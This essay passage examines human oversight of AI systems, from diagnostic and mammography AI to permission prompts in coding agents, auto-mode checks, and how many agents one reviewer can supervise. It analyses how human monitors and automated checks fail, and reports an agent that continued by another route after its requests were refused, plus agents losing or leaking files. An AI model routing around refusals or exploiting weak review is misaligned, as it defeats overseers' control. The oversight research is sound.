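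The doctors could have noticed that the AI was unreliable from how often they disagreed with it. The doctor in the example would disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 3 recordings in 10, with a 50% accurate one on 5, and with one that is always wrong on 7 or 8. Few people will keep such a tally while listening to heart sounds, but software could keep it for each doctor and across all the doctors in a hospital. This requires doctors to record their judgements before they see the advice, so cognitive forcing might be more useful for monitoring the AI than for improving each decision. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect malfunctions at scale.

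The conflicting results also come from different tasks. Cognitive forcing should help most when people would know the right answer if they thought about it. Someone who looks closely at a plate of food may see that the AI has overlooked the bread. But a faint heart murmur may remain ambiguous after three replays, and the doctor's own answer then does little to stop them from deferring to a system with a reported accuracy of 96%.

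Judging first takes longer, but it might help doctors keep their skills. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. They found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months after. This fits Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they seldom use, but the study was not randomized, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

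### Explanations can persuade as well as inform

Another proposed remedy is to show why the AI gave its answer, for example with a heatmap highlighting the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the answer. A doctor who sees that the AI relied on a label in the corner of the image can ignore its advice.

Sánchez describes two weaknesses of explanations. Many are approximations that a separate method calculates after the AI has produced its answer, and two such methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. An explanation can also make advice more convincing without helping the doctor tell whether the advice is right. For example, a heatmap over the lung looks equally reasonable whether the shadow there is a tumour or a blood vessel.

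In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, participants interpreted X-rays and then saw a heatmap and the AI's diagnosis. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on images where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6.

If these averages held for any mix of images, the feedback would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. A hospital that only wants more correct readings could accept this, but one that relies on its staff to catch the AI's mistakes could not, because when the AI was wrong, its feedback made people less accurate than they had been alone. The figures combine the heatmap and the verdict, so they don't show which of them misled people.

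Changing doctors' attitudes may not be enough either. A pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, gave four groups of radiologists different messages meant to change their attitude to AI. The groups' error rates did not differ significantly, and overall the radiologists' decisions followed the AI's suggestions closely.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a Stanford University analysis that helps reconcile the mixed results. Explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a good reason to check. For heart sounds, the AI could mark the half-second in which it detected a murmur, and a doctor could replay just that part. If the AI missed a murmur, it would have nothing to mark, so explanations of this kind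 are more useful against false alarms than against missed disease, where Taib's readers most needed help.

### Sending a mammogram to one reader or two

The second way of combining doctors and AI is to have the AI decide how much attention each case gets. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one in a hundred shows cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI could direct the second reading to the women most likely to benefit.

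Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher.

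The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that number and the hit rate. The figures for cancers found and for readings come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises.

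| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44.2% fewer | |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction. The counts behind it are 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, and the uncertainty runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that they would accept anything up to 20% more. So the trial shows that interval cancers did not become much more common while radiologists did far less reading, but it doesn't show that they became rarer.

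AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers occurred. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. According to Springer Medicine, two commentators raised this possibility after the trial's interim results about the additional in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Such cancers also raise the hit rate, because each counts as a success. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

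MASAI doesn't prove that sorting cases works better than checking advice, because the radiologists in the AI group read cases that the software had sorted and also saw its scores and marks. Still, the trial has a large advantage over the reader experiments because it measured what happened to real patients when a real system made errors at its natural rate.

### What triage does to prevalence

Sorting cases by urgency or risk is called triage. It makes disease more common among the cases that doctors read closely, which could reduce the misses that come with rare targets. If p is the prevalence among all women, and the AI picks out a share q of the women that includes a share s of the cancers, the prevalence in the selected group is

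p × s / q

The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, who ran the baggage-screening experiments, warned in a Diagnostic Imaging article (2025) that the gain can be small. If the AI sets aside half the women, none of whom has cancer (q = 0.5, s = 1), prevalence among the rest rises only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

The gain is larger if the selected group is small. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the software version that MASAI used to past mammograms. It gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and to 45.0% of the interval cancers. Suppose that among 10,000 women there are 50 cancers that standard screening would find and 18 that would appear later, roughly as in the Swedish control group, and that the top score goes to one woman in ten:

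| | Women | Cancers | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score, two readers | 1,000 | about 52 | 5.2% |
| Lower scores, one reader | 9,000 | about 16 | 0.18% |
| All | 10,000 | 68 | 0.68% |

Cancer is almost eight times as common in the closely read group as among all the women. A radiologist reading that group would see cancer in about one of every 19 cases, so "no" is no longer nearly always the right answer. Seeing cancer more often might explain part of MASAI's higher detection rate, but the radiologists also had marks to guide them and a second reader, and the trial can't separate these effects.

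Cancer is rarer than before among the other 9,000 women, at about one case in 550. Many of those cancers would be impossible to find. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the screening images of 119 women who later had interval cancers. Radiologists could see no sign of cancer in 69% of them, even in retrospect. If the same holds here, a single reader would have nine or ten visible cancers to find in 9,000 mammograms.

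A visible cancer with a low AI score is easier to miss because only one reader checks the scan, and that reader rarely sees a cancer in this group and knows the AI rated the risk low. If two readers each independently found 71% of such cancers, as Taib's readers did without AI, together they would find about 92%. One reader influenced by the AI would find 39%, the rate from the same experiment. This comparison is pessimistic because two readers tend to overlook the same faint cancers and the experiment used a deliberately difficult set. MASAI's interval-cancer rate suggests that, overall, better detection elsewhere at least roughly made up for any such losses, but an average can't show whether the women with low scores were worse off.

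A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but it gave that score to 44.5% of the interval cancers, no more than the older version did.

A screening programme could have a second radiologist read a random sample of the low-score mammograms to find out what the single readers miss. But only about one in 1,000 of these mammograms shows a visible cancer, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one, and the first reader might well have found it already. The programme would need a very large sample, or it could plant mammograms with known cancers among the routine ones, as airports plant weapons to test their screeners. Counting interval cancers avoids the extra reading, but it can take two years to show that the AI has begun to give low scores to women with cancer.

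## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Software developers face a choice like the one in breast screening, between checking every step of an AI's work and letting software pick out the steps that need human review. A coding agent is an AI system that writes programs and acts on the developer's computer, for example by editing files or running tests. Many agents ask for permission before they act, so the developer reviews each action.

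The developer types a task, such as fixing a bug. A language model proposes an action, often a shell command (a line of text that tells the operating system to do something). The program around the model compares the action with a set of rules and runs it, refuses it or shows it to the developer. The developer can usually approve it once, approve all similar actions from then on, or reject it. The model then gets the result and proposes its next action. A session can run to hundreds of these cycles, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

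Permission rules determine how often the developer has to answer a prompt. Claude Code, a widely used agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally required approval by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

### What a command doesn't tell the developer

To judge a request, the developer needs the same facts as in the old-logs example, including the original goal and the likely effect. A typical prompt shows only the command, and its effect may not be clear from that. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py". This routine-looking command runs whatever code the file setup.py contains, so the developer can't judge it without opening that file.

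Longer commands can be just as obscure. In another of their examples, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. Codex asked for permission to run a line of code that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, changes the word and then searches the file for the result. Its only effect was to change "hello" to "replaced", which a few words could have described. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about that editing command, so a developer who chose it to save time would have allowed other edits as well.

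Some requests look harmless even to a person who understands the command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, the reviewer has to remember where the file's contents came from.

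Developers deal with permission requests partly by reading them selectively. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests, and let them choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, 32% said they check which file the request names, and 21% said they approve by default. Three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

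Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its commands carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports how 203 developers described their habits. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, because a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the finished program.

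### 97% of prompts, 61% of plans

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company blames approval fatigue, in which users scrutinize permission requests less after seeing many harmless ones.

The approval rate is weak evidence of this by itself, because nearly all the commands may be harmless. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, since the agent may have improved and the two figures may describe different groups of people. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

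Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more than single commands. That is plausible, but people may also find more to object to in a plan. There are usually several ways to do a task, and a developer can reject a safe plan because they prefer another way. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task and 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky command. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous step in one.

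User reports give more direct evidence that approval habits contribute to harm. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents losing, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let this happen. They counted the user's review among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of these the user had turned on blanket approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action (a few reports had both problems). They counted the model among the causes in 168 reports and the safeguards in the surrounding program in 218, so the user's review was the least common of the three causes.

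Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent and uninformative prompts drive people to blanket approval, because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports can't show how often blanket approval ends badly, since people post about lost files but seldom about sessions where nothing went wrong. It's also uncertain why people stop reading the prompts. Zhong and colleagues mention decision fatigue, but the large study of Swedish nurses found little support for that idea. The people Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave more ordinary reasons, such as a deadline three hours away, or the thought that an agent isn't saving any time if it needs a click every ten seconds. A third of the practitioners in the survey said they had become less careful over time.

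### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured directly how often people miss a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

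The company compared the testers with auto mode, a setting in which a separate AI model checks actions before they run. It lets ordinary actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it let through. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

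| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped 89.0%, so human review would have stopped six more, or about half a percentage point. Even this gain assumes that the testers would have been equally careful if they had known about the check.

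The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have stopped about 16 if they had been as likely to stop these commands as any others. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, perhaps because they looked less alarming. A second reviewer helps most by catching errors that the first one misses, but the testers missed most of these.

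Testers had to read many prompts to catch those six commands. If each tester answered 50 prompts, for example, together they read more than 52,000. Every test session contained a dangerous command, and such commands are presumably much rarer in ordinary sessions. The reading could still be worthwhile if one of the six commands would have wiped a company's customer records.

### Early and late in the session

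Testers who met the dangerous command early in their session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well early and late in the session.

Each tester met only one dangerous command, so this fall comes from comparing different people and may not be a vigilance decrement, though it looks like one. Those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the testers who clicked quickly. Suppose that careful testers stop 30% of dangerous commands and hasty ones 4%, however long they have been working. An early group that is half careful would then stop 17%, and a late group with only one careful tester in 25 would stop about 5%, even though nobody had become less careful.

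Such a lopsided split is unlikely, so at least some of the fall is probably real. Researchers could find out how much by placing several dangerous commands in each session, though a tester who noticed the first would be on guard for the rest. Even a real fall might not come from tiredness, because fifty harmless prompts in a row give a tester reason to expect that the next one is harmless.

### Did the testers fail to see the danger?

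Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can separate their sensitivity from their criterion. The table shows three false-alarm rates that would all fit the same 13.6% hit rate:

| Harmless commands rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.09 |

In the top row, the testers can't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones at all and need clearer prompts or more training. In the bottom row, they can tell them apart fairly well but seldom reject anything, so planting dangerous commands and giving the testers feedback might help, as in baggage screening. The comparison has no false-alarm rate for the automated check either, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands.

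The testers, too, had less reason to read closely than a developer working on a live product, because the code wasn't their own and nothing they cared about was at risk. They also knew less about the systems involved, since a developer may recognize the name of their employer's main database in a command. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The company published the experiment in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and used it to justify the change.

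Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may exist because people doing riskier work preferred manual approval.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

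No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest study is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which was preregistered and tested people without a software background. In one group, 34 people approved or rejected each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. People blocked about 60% of these and approved 94% of the necessary actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.66.

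These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but their task was easier. Each prompt described the action in plain language, there were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Some of the "misses" were also matters of preference. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would want. Together, the two studies suggest that people don't inevitably approve everything, but that they are more likely to miss dangers that are rare and described in technical language.

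### Prompts that state the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. Eighty volunteers, 20 per prompt type, each judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe. The d′ and c values in the table are rough because they come from pooled approval rates.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
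| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The last version quotes the user's original restriction, describes what the action would do given the earlier steps, and leaves the decision to the reviewer. In the invoice example, the reviewer reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

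With fuller prompts, people became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones and needed less evidence to refuse. Most of the gain came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points plausibly ranges from a drop of about 20 points to a rise of about 4. For violations that depended on several linked steps, the rearranged version did no better than the log. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so their miss rates would probably be higher in ordinary work.

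A prompt that spells out the consequence takes about twice as long to answer as one with a short description. At the median times, 100 requests would take 55 minutes instead of 27. A developer who already resents the short prompts is unlikely to accept the longer ones unless there are far fewer of them.

### Fewer and larger units of review

The unit of review is whatever a person approves or rejects in a single decision. It can be one command, a plan for the whole task or a finished set of changes. Larger units mean fewer decisions, so the reviewer has more time for each. If a task has 60 commands and the developer takes 5 seconds to review each one, the review takes 5 minutes. If the developer reviewed only the plan and the result, the same 5 minutes would allow two and a half minutes for each.

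Grouping commands into larger batches also makes each review more likely to include an error. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and the harmful ones are scattered at random, about one in 17 batches of 60 commands will contain a harmful one. A reviewer who finds a problem in one batch out of 17 has more reason to keep looking than one who finds a problem in one prompt out of 1,000.

The drawback is that the harmful command is now one line among 60. More than half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said that large changes, or changes across many files, are hard to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write. A mistake in an early step can also spoil every step after it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the end result.

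Developers can review a plan early enough to prevent harm, while a review of finished changes may come too late, but the agent may depart from the plan. Rejecting a plan shows that the developer dislikes the approach, whereas rejecting one command may leave the agent free to reach the same result another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. He couldn't tell whether it was still staying within his limits.

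Finished changes show what the agent actually did, but reviewing them prevents harm only if the developer can still undo them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent the effects of each command so that the agent can correct itself. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the damage stayed in the temporary area, where the user could reject it, though a hurried developer might not notice it. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system still asks for permission before an agent opens sensitive files.

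### Which decisions to leave to people

An automated check can remove most of the routine prompts, but people don't necessarily become more careful with those that remain. In another group in Yan's study, an AI model approved 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that were out of bounds. The 44 people in this group blocked 54% of those 7, no better than the group that judged all 18. The hospital in Baltimore had a similar result when it removed its less important drug alerts. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, though, so a filter might help more over a full working day.

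Asking people to set rules in advance didn't work well either. Yan had 35 other people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until a prompt appeared. They then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that reached them.

It may be better to choose which actions to show people by how bad the result would be and whether anyone could reverse it. Practitioners already think this way. Salerno and colleagues found that 69% of those they surveyed are less willing to let an agent delete files, and suggest that prompts should state whether an action can be rolled back. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. A developer could then let an agent edit a separate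 copy of the code without interruption, and still look closely at any change to the live payment system.

Anthropic still recommends that developers review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In an earlier article, the company described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems.

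An experiment in which people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands doesn't rule out this advice, because those people were answering one prompt after another about code that wasn't theirs. The experiment didn't test how well developers do when they get one request a day, know the system and see the likely effect. A company could test this by planting harmful changes in a copy of the live system.

For everything else, auto mode lets the developer supervise the agent instead of approving each action, a role known as "human on the loop." Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, which leaves developers time to run several agents at once.

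## One person supervising several AI agents

Each agent a developer runs needs someone to check its work now and then, even if it can go for long stretches without asking anything. How many agents one person can supervise depends on how long each can run unattended and how much of that person's time it takes when it needs help.

Robotics researchers turned this into a simple estimate about twenty years ago. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used that name for the number of robots one person can operate at once:

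N = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. The number of robots one person can supervise is N = NT/IT + 1. If AI agents can run unattended for 12 minutes and each intervention takes 4, one person can supervise 12/4 + 1 = 4 agents. While one agent runs for 12 minutes, the person spends 4 minutes on each of the other three, and then the first needs attention again.

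In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed a related measure, the share of a person's attention that one robot requires. In the example, each agent takes 4 of every 16 minutes, or a quarter of the person's time, so four agents leave no time to spare.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's experiments with simulated robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that this number depended heavily on the task. The fan-out formula can give much larger numbers when interventions are short. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports a robot that needed 21 seconds of help for 2,472 seconds of work, which would give a fan-out of about 119. The paper estimates only that ten such robots would take up 8.5% of an operator's time, and warns that an average doesn't limit how many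 robots might call for help at the same time.

### Waiting and catching up

Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argued in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that estimates of how many drones one operator can control should include the time the drones spend waiting for the operator. A drone may wait because the operator has to work out what is going on, is busy with another drone, or hasn't noticed that this one needs help.

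Suppose the person in the example needs 2 minutes to work out what an agent was doing before starting the 4 minutes of useful work. Each intervention then takes 6 minutes, and N falls to 12/6 + 1 = 3. Two minutes may be too little for complicated work, since people took longer to resume even simple tasks after an interruption.

Agents get less done when they have to wait for a busy person, even if nobody has to catch up. The estimate of four agents assumes that they take turns perfectly. If running times and interventions vary at random around the same averages of 12 and 4 minutes, sometimes two agents will need help at once and sometimes none will. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 4 minutes each time an agent stops, although the person is idle 21% of the time. Each agent works about 60% of the time, compared with 75% if they took turns perfectly.

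With many robots, even choosing which one to help can overwhelm an operator. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) lists earlier attempts to deal with this, such as software that filters the robots' requests or gives priority to the robots that will stop soonest.

The third cause of waiting, failing to notice that an agent needs attention, is probably the most serious for AI agents. A supervisor can see on a map that a drone has stopped moving, but an AI agent that misunderstands its task at minute 2 may keep producing plausible work until it asks a question at minute 12. Its true neglect time is then closer to 2 minutes than to 12, and anyone who puts 12 into the formula will run too many agents.

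Longer unattended runs also raise N only if the interventions stay short. With the ninefold increase that Anthropic reports for auto mode, a 12-minute run would last 108 minutes and N would rise from 4 to 28. But if the work to check also grows ninefold, and checking it takes 36 minutes, N stays at 4.

### Requests in a queue

The limit can also be expressed in reviews instead of agents. A reviewer who takes 90 seconds per request on average can handle 40 an hour, but only if another request is always waiting. If λ requests arrive per hour at random times and the reviewer can handle μ per hour, the average wait in hours before a review begins is

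wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

With 30 requests an hour, that is 0.75/10 of an hour, or 4.5 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Time per review | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 s | 50% | 1.5 min | 0.5 |
| 30 | 90 s | 75% | 4.5 min | 2 |
| 36 | 90 s | 90% | 13.5 min | 8 |
| 38 | 90 s | 95% | 28.5 min | 18 |
| 38 | 60 s | 63% | 1.7 min | 1 |

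Going from 30 requests an hour to 38 adds about a quarter to the work but makes the wait six times as long. A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has almost no spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell. At 40 requests an hour or more, the backlog keeps growing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists saturated oversight among the failures that can arise when many agents work together.

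The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, that review times vary a lot (many short, a few long), that one person takes requests in order, and that the request rate stays the same long enough for the queue to settle. These assumptions often fail. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, waits would be half as long. At 38 requests an hour, the queue needs far more than a working day to settle, so waits would be shorter if the reviewer started each morning with no backlog. Agents may also stop sending requests while they wait for an answer, which would shorten waits further. But a broken test server could make several agents ask for help at once, and waits would then be longer.

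The formula also assumes that the reviewer keeps taking 90 seconds per request however long the queue gets. In practice, people may shorten their reviews. This is tempting because, as the last row of the table shows, spending 60 seconds on each request reduces the average wait from 28.5 minutes to less than 2. A manager who looks only at the queue will see the shorter wait but not any additional errors that get through.

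### A company where output doubled

Reviewers at one software company seem to have adapted in a similar way. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer. (A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the product.)

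Developers at the company submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one colleague | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a colleague who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
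| Approved by a colleague without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged into the product | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If comments are a sign of careful review, people did about as much careful reviewing as before, but spread it over far more code. Total volume rose 3.1-fold, and the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

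Code quality did not visibly collapse. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

These measures can rule out a sudden breakdown but not a slow loss of quality. Changes also merge when a reviewer is lenient, and developers undo a change only if someone notices the fault. A security hole or badly organized code may cause no trouble for years. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch, in which case less human review did little harm.

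The study can't show that overload caused the thinner reviews either. Late in the study period, the company deliberately began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers may also read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, and AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same developers. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so output may rise less at other companies.

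Evidence from public software projects is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, where people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For contributors it classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in a constant set of active repositories. These contributors' work already got less review before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole gap. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those written by people. Reviewers may be reading fewer changes but commenting more on the ones they read.

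### The survey on "AI brain fry"

Supervising AI may also exhaust people. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* reports on a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. Some described a "buzzing" feeling, mental fog or headaches.

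According to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but those who used four or more reported a sharp drop. People with brain fry reported 39% more major errors than those without it, according to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it’s affecting your business*.

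The survey measured how people felt at one time, so it can't establish that overseeing AI made them tired. People in demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and be more exhausted for other reasons. Respondents were also asked about a symptom and its cause together, so workers worn out by deadlines had to guess how much of their exhaustion was due to AI. They reported their own errors too, and tired people may simply remember more of their mistakes.

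The result about four tools does not establish a fan-out of three, because a tool that drafts emails and a tool that runs ten coding agents each count as one. People who juggle many tools may also have had more chaotic jobs already. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in problems that better management can solve. The survey is reasonable evidence that a minority of AI users find the work exhausting, but it includes no hit rate for people who oversee AI, whether or not they are tired.

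### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

A tired reviewer can recover overnight, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight can also do lasting harm, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who leave a task to an agent practise it less, so they gradually lose the skill they need to judge the agent's work, as Bainbridge said of plant operators. They also follow the work less closely, and when something goes wrong they must first find out what the agent has been doing.

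Careless approvals may then affect the agent itself. If a developer trains an agent on its users' responses, and tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, which make the next review easier to skip. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility they have not observed.

The evidence cited for the rest of the argument is uneven. Early research found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people were getting help with a task, not overseeing one. In other cited research, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but they don't show that the developers' judgement had got worse. Someone who reads an agent's code every day might even keep some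 skills in practice. A convincing test would follow the same overseers for months and measure whether they come to catch fewer planted errors.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to software and working arrangements. At important moments, the software could prompt the reviewer to state the assumption behind an approval. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. Software could also check whether a reviewer's reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same, or whether the reviewer stops asking for information when more is at stake. If the reviewer misses a planted error, the employer could give them a break or a different task.

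Employers could also rotate people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI, and have them practise regularly without AI. The person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge the reviewers' performance.

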